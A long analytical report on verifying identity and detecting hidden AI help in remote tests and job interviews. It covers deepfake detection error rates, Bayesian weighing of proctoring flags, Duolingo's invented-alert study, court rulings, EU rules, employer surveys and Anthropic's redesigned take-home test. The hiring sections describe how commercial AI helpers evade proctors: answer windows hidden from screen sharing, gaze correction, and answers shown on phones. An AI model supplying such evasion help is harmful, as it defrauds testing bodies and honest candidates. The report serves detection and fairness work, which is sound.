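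Software does much better under favourable conditions. Müller and Choong's own detector was right 94.5% of the time. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a vendor's account of an independent ranking, reports that the vendor's best models made three errors in 4,524 files. But results vary greatly with the program that made the voice. *RVCBench* (2026) measured equal error rates, meaning the error rate when a detector is set so that the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real voices it wrongly flags. One widely used detector's rate ranged from 0% to 57% across voice generators, and guessing would give 50%. A testing body should therefore pay more attention to a detector's worst results than to its average.

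### Checking again during the test

An identity check at the start can't detect a candidate who leaves afterwards. Duolingo says it verifies identity throughout its English test, using face matching and typing patterns among other signals. Its software also flags possible deepfakes for human proctors.

The more often software checks a candidate's face, the more likely it is to flag an honest candidate by mistake. Suppose it compares the face with the passport photo once a minute for an hour, with a false non-match rate of 1%. If errors were independent, 45% of honest candidates would fail at least one comparison. Acting only on three failures in a row would reduce the share of honest candidates flagged to less than 0.01%, but a stand-in could then take over for a minute or two unnoticed. In practice, errors cluster among people with poor lighting or an old photo, who could fail again and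 again.

Repeated checks are also less effective than the opening check at catching a face swap. Candidates spend most of a test looking at the screen, which is closer to holding still than to the actions that exposed the swaps in Firc and colleagues' experiment. Asking for a head turn at random moments would help, but would interrupt the test and could disadvantage candidates who have difficulty moving.

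### Unequal errors and the cost to privacy

The rates of both kinds of face-matching error can differ between groups. A high false non-match rate keeps more of a group's honest candidates out of the test, while a high false match rate makes it easier for a proxy to impersonate them. NIST requires that no group's rate be more than 25% higher than the overall rate, and that the same threshold apply to everyone. If the overall false non-match rate is 0.6%, for example, no group's may exceed 0.75%.

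Checking compliance takes a lot of data. Telling 0.6% from 0.75% with reasonable confidence would take more than 10,000 genuine comparisons for each group, and the government test had 1,632 volunteers in total. That test did find some larger problems. Failures to extract the portrait from the document varied between demographic groups for a couple of vendors. Some active liveness checks had higher error rates among older users, according to Paravision, which sells passive checks.

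Collecting biometric data creates a privacy risk because people can't replace a face as they can a stolen password. NIST requires explicit consent, a published retention period and a documented way to delete the data. It recommends, but doesn't require, deletion when the person asks. Consent means less when anyone who refuses would lose a licence or a university place, unless the programme offers an equally good alternative, such as an identity check by a person at a test centre.

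Programmes also have a security reason to keep face data. They can find a proxy who works for many customers by searching each new face against those of all previous candidates, but this requires storing honest people's faces. NIST allows up to one false hit per 1,000 searches, so screening 100,000 candidates could produce 100. It forbids turning anyone away over a hit until a person has reviewed it, since the match may be a twin. A good face swap would defeat the search, because each session would show the customer's face instead of the proxy's.

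### The right face and somebody else's answers

NIST defines the goal of identity verification as linking a claimed identity to the real person taking part. That goal doesn't cover where the person's answers come from. A candidate can show a genuine passport, honestly pass the face match, liveness check and every other identity check, and still repeat an AI's words in their own voice. If 1,000 candidates include ten proxies and 80 people with hidden AI help, a perfect identity check would remove only the ten proxies. People can also do their own work under a false identity, as some North Korean workers do in remote jobs.

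To show that a performance belongs to the verified person, a programme would have to establish that this person stayed for the whole test and produced the speech or keystrokes, and that no other person or tool supplied the content. Repeated face checks help with the first requirement. For the second, a camera could show the candidate's hands while trusted hardware records the keys, or software could check that the voice matches the lip movements. Comparing typing behaviour across sessions can link them to the same typist, but it can't show where the ideas came from.

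The last requirement is the hardest because no camera or microphone can record where an idea came from. A programme can only block the ways help might reach a candidate. Duolingo scans candidates' ears for hidden devices, but that doesn't reveal text on a second screen. Controlling the room and the equipment blocks more of these routes, but brings back the cost and travel of a test centre. Otherwise, the programme has to look for evidence in the candidate's performance, for instance by asking them to explain or adapt an answer where no help can reach them.

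## From a flag to a fair decision

A testing body that flags a candidate still has to decide what to do. The decision depends on how likely it is that the candidate cheated and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A detector's error rates alone aren't enough to work out that likelihood.

### What one flag is worth

Niu and colleagues found that Duolingo's copy-typing detector, which checks a candidate's keystrokes for the rhythm of transcription, catches 41.4% of copy-typing at a 1% false positive rate. Suppose 10,000 candidates take the test and 3% copy-type. The detector would flag about 124 of the 300 copy-typists and about 97 of the 9,700 honest candidates. If the testing body cancelled every flagged score, about 44% of the people it punished would be innocent.

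The result changes a great deal with the share of candidates who copy-type:

| Share who copy-type | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 21 | 100 | 17% |
| 3% | 124 | 97 | 56% |
| 10% | 414 | 90 | 82% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. A programme that deters cheating also moves up the table, so its flags become less trustworthy even though the detector hasn't changed.

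The same calculation is easier to extend when written in odds. If C means the candidate copy-typed, H that they were honest and F that the detector flagged them, then

$$\frac{P(C \mid F)}{P(H \mid F)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(H)} \times \frac{P(F \mid C)}{P(F \mid H)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times as often the flag appears with copy-typing as without it. Here it is 41.4%/1%, or 41.4. Odds of 3 to 97 are about 0.031, and multiplying by 41.4 gives odds of 1.28, or the 56% probability in the table.

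The likelihood ratio can differ between groups. The detector's false positive rate was 2.8% in Eastern Asia and 0.2% in Northern America. If the detector catches the same share of copy-typing in both regions, and 3% of candidates copy-type in both, about 31% of flags are correct in Eastern Asia and about 86% in Northern America.

### Adding a second piece of evidence

If two pieces of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose a candidate repeatedly looks at the same spot beside the screen, and this happens in 60% of copy-typing sessions and 6% of honest ones. The likelihood ratio is 10, which raises the odds of copy-typing after the flag from 1.28 to 12.8, and the probability from 56% to 93%.

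Independence here means that honest candidates whom the detector flags are no more likely to look away than other honest candidates, and that the same holds among candidates who copy-type. This may well be false. An honest candidate who stares at the wall while planning a sentence, then types it in one go, could look suspicious to both the detector and the proctor. If 40% of the honest candidates whom the detector flags also look away, looking away has a likelihood ratio of only 60/40, or 1.5, and the probability rises to just 66%.

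Repeated flags from the same detector are even easier to overrate. Suppose one honest candidate in 50 has a typing style that triggers the detector half the time, and the others never trigger it. The average false positive rate is still 1%, but an honest candidate who gets flagged, retakes the test and types in the same way has a 50% chance of another flag. The second flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most 2, which puts the probability of copy-typing at no more than 72%, rather than the 98% you would get by multiplying the odds by 41 twice.

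A programme can estimate these overlaps from sessions it knows to be honest. It needs to count how often the second sign appears among honest candidates who also showed the first, not among all honest candidates.

### What reviewers did with invented alerts

Most programmes rely on a human reviewer for the second piece of evidence, but a reviewer who knows about the alert isn't independent of it. Belzak and colleagues measured how much this matters at Duolingo. They picked test sessions in which the copy-typing detector had raised no alert and proctors had found no misconduct, added a false copy-typing alert to each, and mixed them in with the proctors' normal work. The proctors didn't know that any alerts were false. All the candidates already had certified scores, so the experiment couldn't harm them.

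The first study, in January and February 2025, used 170 sessions. Under the guidelines at the time, proctors were to check the video for irregular typing, unusual body movements and irregular eye movements. They rejected 50% of the invented alerts. In the other half, they found signs of cheating in sessions with no known sign of it.

In March, Duolingo removed irregular typing from the list because the alert was already about typing. It added the presence of an external resource and told proctors not to uphold an alert if they saw nothing suspicious. In a second study that July, which used 170 different sessions, proctors rejected 71% of the alerts.

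Belzak and colleagues also compared the three largest nationality groups. Americans, Canadians and French people made up the "Western" group. The table gives the share of invented alerts that proctors rejected, with the number of test-takers in brackets:

| | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 68% (25) | 87% (30) |
| Chinese | 18% (28) | 71% (17) |
| Indian | 40% (15) | 58% (19) |

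Under the original guidelines, proctors upheld 82% of the false accusations against Chinese test-takers and 32% of those against Western ones, a significant difference (p < 0.001). The gap between Indian and Western test-takers fell just short of significance in the first study (p = 0.088) but was significant in the second (p = 0.029). The improvement for Chinese test-takers was also significant. The paper is inconsistent about the improvement for Western test-takers, which it reports as significant in the discussion but not in the results (p = 0.104).

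The researchers suggest that a mismatch between proctors and candidates may be one cause, since 70% of the proctors came from the Americas or Europe and 13% from Asia. *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring* (Belzak, Burstein and von Davier, 2025) had already found that the nationality of both proctor and candidate affected the chance of a rule-violation flag, while age and gender did not.

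A likelihood ratio can also show how much a proctor's review adds to an alert. Under the revised guidelines, proctors upheld 29% of the invented alerts. If they uphold 90% of correct ones, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 3 and raises the 56% from the first table to about 80%. Under the original guidelines, they upheld 82% of the invented alerts for Chinese test-takers. That gives a ratio of about 1.1, so a review that looked like a safeguard would have raised the 56% only to about 58%.

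The groups are small, so the percentages for each nationality are rough. The two studies also took place months apart, after a change in the test's visual design, so something other than the guidelines may explain part of the improvement. And the experiment covered only one kind of alert.

It is also unclear whether the proctors became too lenient. They rejected 9% of genuine alerts before the revision and 13% after it, a significant increase (p = 0.003), but nobody knows which of those alerts were correct. If proctors reject real false alarms as often as they rejected invented ones (50% before the revision and 71% after it), at most about 18% of genuine alerts were false in either period (9/50 and 13/71). That would match the bottom row of the first table, where the base rate of copy-typing is 10%.

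Proctors may instead find it harder to clear an honest person whose typing really does look like copying than one whose alert was invented, particularly as the researchers left out any session that had needed a second review. In that case, proctors reject fewer than 71% of the false alarms that arise in practice, and more than 18% of the alerts could be false.

Duolingo's method is a useful check that other programmes could copy. They could also have a second person review the recording without knowing about the alert, which would make the two judgements much closer to independent.

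### How sure is sure enough

Civil courts usually decide whether a claim is more likely true than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities. American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence for some serious matters, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. A testing body can choose its own standard within the law and its contract with the candidate.

One way to choose is to compare the harms. If wrongly punishing an honest candidate is k times as bad as letting a cheat through, the body should act only when the probability of cheating is above k/(k + 1). With 3% of candidates cheating, the evidence needed rises quickly:

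| Harm of a false accusation compared with a missed cheat | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 32 |
| 9 times | 90% | 291 |
| 99 times | 99% | 3,201 |

A copy-typing flag, with a ratio of 41, is enough only in the first row.

The value of k depends on what happens next, so it makes little sense to have one threshold for every outcome. Holding a score back for a week while somebody investigates does an honest candidate little harm, unless an application deadline falls in that week. A retest takes more time and causes more stress but preserves the candidate's prospects. Cancelling a score without a retest may mean they lose a university place. A ban can end a career before it starts, and it amounts to an accusation of misconduct, whereas a cancellation can mean only that the score isn't reliable enough to use.

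Testing bodies also have to decide whether to act against individuals or everyone. Mexico's largest university, UNAM, faced this choice in 2026 after holding its admissions exam online for the first time. CNN's *A top Mexican university used AI to prevent exam cheating* (2026) reports that UNAM annulled about 3,000 of some 150,000 tests because of an unusually high number of perfect scores. The pattern suggested that candidates had used AI or seen the questions in advance, but didn't show which. UNAM suspended enrolment for everybody during the investigation, including an applicant who was not under suspicion and had travelled 400 km for each of his four attempts. Many students blamed the AI monitoring system for treating them unfairly.

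Two weeks later, Век's *Мировой кризис доверия к экзаменам* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by the Guardian, reported that UNAM had ordered 58,000 applicants to sit the exam again, about 19 times the number of tests it had first annulled. A general re-sit doesn't single anyone out, but most of the people who have to take it may have done nothing wrong.

### What courts have asked for

Indian courts have distinguished between these two responses. *Under What Circumstances Cancellation of An Examination Is Justified?* (Singh, 2026) reports a Gauhati High Court ruling that authorities may cancel a whole exam only when cheating has compromised the process systemically and they can't separate tainted candidates from the rest.

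Punishing selected candidates requires more. The Staff Selection Commission, which recruits for government jobs, had barred a candidate named Himanshi from its exams for seven years, alleging that she and others had moved to compromised terminals during a computer-based test and done outstandingly well there. In *Union Of India & Ors vs Himanshi & 34Ors* (Shankar, 2026), the Delhi High Court refused to uphold the ban. The judge held that authorities that penalise particular candidates have to establish unfair means against each of them, although courts should normally be slow to overrule an expert committee.

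The Commission's case against Himanshi failed because her new terminals weren't on its own list of compromised ones. Her group as a whole had looked suspicious, but the evidence didn't fit her. But the High Court ruled 19 months after a tribunal had decided in her favour, and a challenge that takes so long may not give a candidate back the job even if it succeeds.

Candidates for American exams may have less protection. The National Board of Medical Examiners invalidated the US medical licensing exam scores of 832 medical graduates from Nepal whom it suspected of cheating, and one of them asked a federal court to restore the scores temporarily. MDedge's *Judge Won’t Overturn Invalidated USMLE Scores* reports that Judge Christopher Cooper refused, putting public safety first and citing "a danger the public should not be forced to shoulder".

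In January 2025 Cooper dismissed the case. According to Bloomberg Law's *Nepali Test-Takers Fail in Bias Suit Against Medical Examiners* (2025), the judge found that the two doctors who sued had waived their claims by signing release forms, and hadn't stated a valid discrimination claim anyway. The ruling shows that a signed release can bar a candidate's claims, but it doesn't settle how strong evidence of cheating has to be.

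### Appeals and published guidance

Most candidates will never get to court, so their main recourse is the testing body's own appeals process. *The Duolingo English Test Responsible AI Standards* (Burstein, 2025) commits the company to an appeals process for test-takers whom it suspects of cheating. Duolingo also promises to document the algorithms that support proctors, train proctors to use them, and give proctors a way to report apparent bias. Burstein acknowledges automation bias, the tendency to favour a system's output, which the invented alerts exposed.

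These are sensible commitments, but the document sets no standard of proof and doesn't say what evidence an accused candidate may see. Its disclaimer says that the document isn't legally binding and that Duolingo's actual processes may differ. Other guidance, such as the CopyDetect manual's warning about similarity indices, is narrower.

An appeal is unlikely to help a candidate who is told only that "our systems detected irregularities". Candidates can't prove that they didn't consult a chatbot, but if they know which passage was flagged, when and why, they might be able to point to a medical condition, a faulty keyboard or a mistake in the records like the one in Himanshi's case. Testing bodies reasonably worry that detailed explanations would help cheats avoid detection. One compromise is to show the full evidence to an independent reviewer and give the candidate a fair summary.

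### European limits on monitoring

The EU's AI Act lists monitoring students and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests as a high-risk use of AI. Providers and users of such systems will have duties that include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. In May 2026 the European Commission published a draft interpretation, *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III*. It covers live monitoring and later review of both online and in-person tests, including by keystroke analysis, facial recognition and screen monitoring.

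The draft leaves out software that checks homework or essays for plagiarism after students have written them unsupervised. It also exempts two uses during tests: an identity check that leaves the decision to a human proctor, and AI that a proctor uses to confirm or reject a suspicion they already had, for instance because a student kept looking away.

So the order of events matters. A proctor who becomes suspicious and then runs a keystroke analysis could be using an exempt system, but a system that sends AI alerts to a proctor for review, as at Duolingo, would not fit the exemption. It's hard to see why the first arrangement is safer. The proctor's suspicion may depend on the candidate's nationality, and a report listing "unusual keystroke patterns" could make a weak hunch look scientific. But the exemption may be narrow, because the European Commission also holds that systems that profile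 individuals are always high-risk.

The category applies to tests in the context of educational and vocational training institutions, which in the draft's broad reading include adult education. It is less clear whether the category covers an independent licensing board that only runs exams.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 under the original Act, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline 2026*, 2026). The Commission's consultation on its draft closed on 23 July 2026 (e-Assessment Association, *EU AI Act*), so the details may also change.

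The EU AI Act already bans AI that infers people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A university therefore can't use software that treats a nervous face as a sign of cheating. Article 22 of the GDPR, which also applies now, restricts decisions that software makes alone when they seriously affect a person. Having a proctor routinely approve whatever the software flags may not satisfy this rule.

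### Acting on statistics alone

Hidden AI help may leave no witness, no accomplice and no device visible on camera. If a testing body always had to produce physical proof, many careful cheats would keep their scores. In November 2026, IANS's *Top scorer in tax accountant exam turns himself in over AI-assisted cheating* (2026) reported that a South Korean candidate had confessed to photographing questions with a miniature camera and reading an AI's answers on a phone. He got 159 of 160 questions right in the first round and came first overall. Suspicion began only when people online noticed his high scores.

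Statistical methods also have error rates that a testing body can measure and publish, whereas few bodies know how often their proctors are wrong. Suppose a million candidates take an exam and 3% of them cheat. A detector that catches 41% of cheats and flags one honest candidate in 100,000 would flag about 12,300 cheats and ten honest people. If the testing body also required a human witness, it would let many of those cheats through to protect the ten honest people, and on a medical exam patients would bear the risk.

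It is hard to know that a detector is that good. To be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below one in 100,000, a programme would need to test it on about 300,000 sessions known to be honest and get no false flags. The programme would also need to recheck the rate whenever the test or its candidates changed. And the detector could well flag the same ten honest people again on a retest.

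A high probability can also come from facts that have little to do with the individual. If 95 of the 100 people in an exam room had the leaked answers and nothing distinguishes the other five, each person is 95% likely to have cheated. Banning one of them on that basis would punish them for being in that room. Giving the whole room a new exam would be fair, because the only justification it needs is that the scores are unreliable, which is true of all 100.

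Statistical evidence can justify withholding a score and offering a prompt, free retest, provided the programme has measured how often it wrongly flags honest candidates like the one it suspects. A ban should require evidence specific to the candidate, such as a recording, a device or a long passage that matches a known source, and the candidate should have had a chance to respond to it. Under this policy, some cheats will face nothing worse than a second exam, but a secure retest will still keep them from getting a licence they can't earn.

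## Job interviews and hiring tests

A testing body can find out how often it wrongly flags honest candidates, because it gives similar tests to thousands of people and keeps the records. Few employers can do this. A firm that fills three posts a year never collects enough answers to a question to know how hard the question is or how long an honest person takes to answer it. Unless the firm buys its tests from a vendor with that data, it can't use person-fit statistics or response-time models. It can also usually reject an applicant without giving a reason, so an applicant whom an interviewer wrongly suspects of using AI may never learn of the suspicion, let alone appeal.

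Employers also spend little on each applicant. *Student Recruitment Survey 2025* (Lai and Hooley, 2025) covers 155 British employers and was produced for the Institute of Student Employers (ISE), a membership body for student recruiters. These employers typically spent £2,600 to hire a graduate, and about 35% of recruitment budgets went on selection and assessment. With an average of 140 applications per vacancy, that is roughly £6.50 per applicant for the whole process, from reading the CV to the final interview. The employers were large recruiters, with about 200 hires each.

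Unlike most examiners, employers later see the people they select do the job, so they can check whether new employees have the skills they showed in the interview. Many make little use of this check. *Resourcing and talent planning report 2026* (Hogarth and McCartney, 2026) surveyed more than 1,000 HR professionals and found that just 19% of organisations measure the return on their recruitment spending. Employers also can't use this check to find out whether rejected applicants had the skills.

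Poor performance can have other causes. Times Higher Education's *Employers fear graduates lack adaptability as AI reshapes work* (2026) reports that more than a third of British employers think their graduate hires fall short of expectations. According to HRreview's *Over half of employers are worried*, employers see a mismatch between how candidates perform in selection and what they can do at work. But many of those candidates studied during lockdown and had little work experience. And in Lai and Hooley's survey, 93% of employers said they often or almost always found graduates of the quality they needed.

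### From the application to the interview

AI can help at every stage of hiring, starting with the application. A tailored cover letter used to take effort, which suggested that the applicant wanted that particular job, but a chatbot can now tailor a hundred of them. ISE's *Students use AI to compete yet oppose AI assessment* found that 66% of candidates who applied for 101 to 200 roles used AI to write CVs and cover letters, compared with 40% of those who sent fewer than 20 applications. *Making Talk Cheap*, a study of a freelance matching service, suggests that employers make worse hires as a result (discussed in College Recruiter, 2026).

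Much of this help doesn't break any rules. In 2025, 46% of employers surveyed by ISE had no problem with candidates using AI at some stages, most often for CVs and cover letters, and 45% had given no guidance on when it was appropriate.

The online test usually comes next, often with nobody watching. About half of employers fully automate their verbal reasoning tests, and 57% their numerical ones, according to ISE's *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025). The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 tested commercial AI helpers for *面试时可3秒作答、窗口“隐身”！AI“枪手”潜入招聘考场* (2026). In a mock aptitude test, the answer appeared on a linked phone about three seconds after the reporter requested it. The test page on the computer never changed, so software that checks whether candidates leave the page would not have detected the help.

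A candidate given a take-home task works alone for hours or days and sends back a finished product. An AI system can do some or all of the work.

Candidates can get hidden AI help during live video interviews, as reporters found in mock interviews. The AI software transcribed each question and began to show an answer about three seconds after the interviewer stopped speaking. When the interviewer asked the candidate to share their screen, the answer window didn't appear in the shared picture. A phone version worked while the candidate held up both hands. The basic interview package cost less than 100 yuan, or roughly $14.

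Elicit's *Engineering interviews in the era of agents*, an account by an AI company of its own hiring, describes candidates who used live AI to answer screening questions and others who changed their appearance with a video filter. (A changed face may also conceal a false identity, as in state-run job fraud.)

Candidates' own reports suggest that perhaps one in ten use AI in tests or interviews. Isherwood (2025), in *Early careers recruitment in 2025*, cites a survey in which one in ten students said they had used AI to complete online tests or during interviews. Lever's *Bots vs. Bots* reports that 28% of job seekers use AI in their search and that 37% of those get suggested interview answers in real time, which is about 10% of all job seekers. Recruiting Headlines' *Hiring managers are concerned about the use of GenAI to cheat* describes a smaller survey, in which 22% of 138 job seekers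 said they had used AI in assessments. Some candidates won't have admitted using AI, but some of those who admitted it may have had permission.

### What the employer surveys count

ISE (2026) reports that 92% of employers "suspected or confirmed" misconduct by students in assessment and selection, up from 85% in 2025 and 78% in 2024. The most common kinds were unauthorised use of AI in interviews and in online assessments. The 2026 survey covered 155 employers, more than 1.7 million applications, and 31,577 hires and work placements.

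ISE's account of the 2025 survey gives the same statistic in reverse, reporting that 15% of employers "had never suspected or identified cheating in assessments". The other 85% would therefore include both an employer that once suspected a single candidate and one that caught fifty. The figure also doesn't measure how many suspicions were correct.

It is also weak evidence of how many candidates cheat. If each employer observed 1,000 candidates closely enough to become suspicious, and each candidate had a one in 400 chance of being suspected, about 92% of employers would have suspected somebody. A one in 660 chance would produce the 78% reported in 2024. But if one candidate in ten uses AI, an employer that interviews 50 people online has a 99.5% chance of meeting at least one who does, so some of the 8% of employers with no concerns have probably missed it.

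The answers about frequency are more informative. The share of employers reporting occasional misconduct rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026, and the share reporting frequent cheating rose from 7% in 2024 to 15% in 2025. Cheating probably increased, though employers who keep reading about AI cheating will also suspect it more readily.

In the 2026 survey, 66% of employers reported at least one graduate misusing AI in an interview, compared with 47% for online assessments, according to Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026), which cites the Guardian's report. Interviewers can notice odd behaviour, whereas an automated test often has no human observer, so the higher figure does not show that interviews attract more cheating.

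The Chinese figures, which 羊城晚报 also reports, come from a 2026 white paper on spring campus recruitment by Nowcoder, a recruitment platform that also sells AI proctoring. Of more than 800 companies, 37.8% thought AI cheating had increased, and 25.9% thought cheating in technical tests and interviews had increased. These figures measure perceived change, so a company that had always seen a lot of cheating could truthfully report no increase.

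HRreview's *Fears of AI cheating in hiring ‘overblown’* reports a survey by Clevry, which sells hiring assessments, in which 62% of HR and recruitment professionals believed candidates were using AI to cheat, but only 26% had seen evidence of it. (Clevry's *AI assessment tools* gives 43% for those "concerned" about such cheating, which may be the answer to a different question.) Clevry's conclusion that employers' fears are exaggerated doesn't follow, because the better the hidden help, the less evidence an employer sees. Seeing evidence is also not the same as confirming a case, which would take something like a confession or a recording of the answer window. None of these surveys reports how many cases employers confirmed.

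### Whether interviewers can tell

Recruiters often say they can recognise live AI help, but honest candidates can show the same signs. Chris Morrow, who runs a Manchester recruitment agency, told Tech Times UK that candidates pause while the software generates a response, fill the gap with phrases like "That's a good question", and then speak in unnaturally formal language. Interviewers posting on Chinese social media mention eyes that keep drifting to the side. These signs make sense given how the tools work, but some candidates show them because they are thinking, nervous, reciting rehearsed answers or speaking a second language.

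A single long pause is weak evidence that a candidate is using AI. Suppose, for illustration, that honest candidates wait two seconds on average before answering, candidates with AI wait four, and both vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. If an interviewer set a cutoff that flagged only 1% of honest answers, it would catch about 16% of the AI-assisted ones. Averaging over ten questions would help a lot if each pause were independent, but slow thinkers pause longer throughout the interview, so averaging helps less.

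As with response times in a written test, it might be better to compare a candidate's pauses with each other, since AI software takes about as long to answer an easy question, such as "Which team did you work in?", as a difficult technical one. But a candidate who uses AI only for the hard questions pauses before the same questions as an honest candidate.

A candidate's gaze is no more dependable as a sign of hidden help. One product in the newspaper's investigation offered, for a fee, to correct the candidate's eye direction in the video. Even without that feature, a candidate can read an answer placed close to the camera.

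People did poorly at spotting AI in controlled experiments on related tasks. Admissions officers' judgements of AI-written essays had an AUROC of 0.70, measured against a detector's verdicts, and listeners recognised 61% of cloned voices. Interviewers have more information than either group and can ask another question, so these results don't transfer directly. To test the recruiters' signs, researchers would need to randomly assign candidates to answer with or without a live AI assistant, then have interviewers who don't know the assignment judge which candidates had help.

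As with any detector, even a fairly good interviewer will wrongly suspect many people if most candidates are honest. Morrow's agency tends to end the interview when it suspects AI. That saves time, but the interviewer then seldom learns whether the suspicion was right, and so can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

Cawley (2026), in *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'*, reports a study in which 90% of recruiters admitted rejecting real candidates they had mistaken for AI. Like ISE's 92%, this is a share of recruiters rather than candidates, so even a low error rate could produce it. If each recruiter dealt with 1,000 real applicants, wrongly rejecting one in 430 would be enough. The finding is still a reason not to reject people on instinct, especially as recruiters can report only the mistakes they know about.

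### How employers have responded

The easiest response is to tell candidates the rules. In ISE's 2026 survey, 82% of employers gave guidance on acceptable AI use, up from 55% a year earlier. The business research company Gartner (2025) advises employers to explain what they allow, mention their efforts to detect fraud, and warn of the legal consequences. Talogy, which sells assessments, says that asking candidates to agree to an honesty contract beforehand significantly reduces misuse.

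Clear rules also make it easier to say what counts as cheating. Wang Yanling, a law professor at South China Normal University, told the Guangzhou newspaper that it is dishonest for candidates to secretly have AI answer for them even if the employer never banned it, particularly if they use a tool built to evade detection. That seems right for a live interview, but it's less obvious for a take-home task with no stated rules, where a programmer might reasonably use the same tools as at work.

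Time limits are another common defence, but they do little against software that answers in three seconds. In ISE's 2025 survey, 29% of employers with measures against misconduct used time limits, while 30% of all employers had no approach to misconduct. Some Chinese employers now require a second camera, but sellers of AI helpers already advertise ways around it.

Gartner also recommends in-person interviews, which remove the easiest routes for hidden help. But most employers can afford to meet only a few finalists, and by then they may have rejected most applicants using an unsupervised test. Suppose 140 people apply for a post and 14 of them have hidden help good enough to take the top places in the online test. If the employer invites the ten highest scorers, all ten will have had help. Meeting them in person may well expose this and prevent a bad hire, but the employer will already have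 rejected every honest applicant. Protecting those applicants would require supervising an earlier stage, which is hard to do on £6.50 per applicant.

Follow-up questions cost less. Liu Ning, who heads a robotics institute at Jinan University in Guangzhou, told the newspaper that AI can help with factual questions but can't invent a candidate's real education, projects and work experience, which an interviewer can verify through detailed conversation. Taken literally, this is too optimistic, because a live assistant also hears the follow-up question and can make up a plausible project. But the interviewer may be able to check answers about the candidate's own past. If a candidate says that a database migration failed because of a particular decision, a former manager can confirm it, and the interviewer can return to it twenty minutes later to see whether the details still agree.

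Other employers allow AI and assess how well candidates use it. Elicit now values the ability to review AI-generated code and calls its absence "conspicuous". This suits an engineering job in which people review such code every day, but it is harder to justify as a general rule. Kogod School of Business' *Student Concerns About AI Tempering Their Use of It in Job Search* (2026) cites a survey of American employers who said that only 13.3% of their jobs require AI skills. An employer that allows AI also has to find a task whose result still depends on the candidate.

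### Anthropic's take-home test

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published an unusually detailed account of that problem. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, by Tristan Hume, describes a test for performance engineers, who make software run faster on specialised AI chips. Hume designed the test in two weeks, after a Twitter post in November 2023 brought in more promising applicants than the company could interview.

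Candidates received a slow but working program for a simulated chip and had four hours to speed it up. Their score was the number of clock cycles the program took, so lower was better. The chip could perform several operations at once, and candidates had to rearrange the work to use this. Hume wanted a task that resembled the job, didn't depend on a single insight, and was deep enough that even a strong candidate couldn't exhaust it. The rules explicitly allowed AI, so using it was not hidden help.

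The test worked well at first. The highest scorer in the first group joined Anthropic and soon found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. About 1,000 people took the test over the next year and a half, and it helped the company hire most of its performance engineers at the time, including several straight from university.

When a candidate can hand the whole task to a model, their score can be written, with higher meaning better, as

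$$S = \max(a, m)$$

where *a* is what the candidate can achieve by working on the problem, with or without AI, and *m* is what the model achieves alone. The test can then only rank candidates whose *a* is above *m*. By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by delegating everything to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them within the four hours, so the test could still identify only the very best.

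For the second version, Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and made that the new starting point. According to test documentation hosted by Mintlify, the original program took 147,734 cycles and the new starting program took 18,532, making it about eight times faster. Hume also added features to the simulated chip and removed a part that Claude had already solved. Candidates now had two hours instead of four, mainly because the longer sessions were hard to schedule. This version lasted several months.

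Hume then gave the test to an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, which reached the pass mark in under an hour. It stopped there because it concluded, as most people do, that the chip's memory speed made further improvement impossible. When Hume told it what cycle count was achievable, it found the trick for getting past the limit. After two hours, it had matched the best result any human had achieved in that time. That candidate had made heavy use of an earlier Claude model.

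Colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume thought a ban would be hard to enforce, and believed that people who still had a role in the work should be able to distinguish themselves with AI available, as they would on the job. Another suggestion was to require candidates to do substantially better than Claude alone. But people typically spent half of the two hours understanding the problem, while Claude worked quickly, so a candidate trying to guide it would always be behind and might do best to just watch.

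Hume's first replacement used a hard problem from Anthropic's own work, which involved rearranging data in a chip's memory without causing delays. Claude Opus 4.5 avoided the difficulty by reorganising the whole calculation, an approach Hume hadn't thought of. Hume changed the problem to rule that out, and Claude at first failed to find the best solution but found it when given more time to think. Hume attributes this success to plentiful training data, since engineers have struggled with this kind of problem on many machines.

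For the second replacement, Hume borrowed an idea from a series of programming games and wrote deliberately strange puzzles for an imaginary machine with a tiny set of instructions. Candidates have to write the shortest programs they can. They get no debugging tools, so they also have to decide whether to build some or have an AI build them. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume tried on it, and colleagues who knew the problem less well than Hume could still outperform the model.

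Hume was reasonably happy with the result but sorry to lose the resemblance to real work, writing that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". Losing that resemblance makes the test a weaker guide to job performance, because someone good at odd puzzles may not be good at improving Anthropic's software. Hume reports that early scores correlated well with the quality of candidates' past work, but gives no figures.

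Anthropic released a version of the original test for anyone to try without a time limit, together with these results:

| Model and conditions | Clock cycles |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, many hours | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, casual session (about equal to the best human in two hours) | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, two hours in Anthropic's testing software | 1,579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, many more than two hours | 1,548 |
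| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours in improved testing software | 1,363 |

The best human solution produced with unlimited time was still substantially faster than any of these. But Hume wrote this in January 2026, and stronger models have come out since, so the human lead and the new puzzles' resistance to AI may no longer hold.

Anthropic could also try each model on its test before candidates could use the model. Other employers learn whether a model can solve their tasks only after its release. Elicit wrote a new take-home task in 2025, and Opus 4.5 solved it almost at the first attempt. These employers have to retest their tasks after every major release, and until they do, they can't tell whether a high score came from the candidate or the model.

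## Remote workers who are not who they say they are

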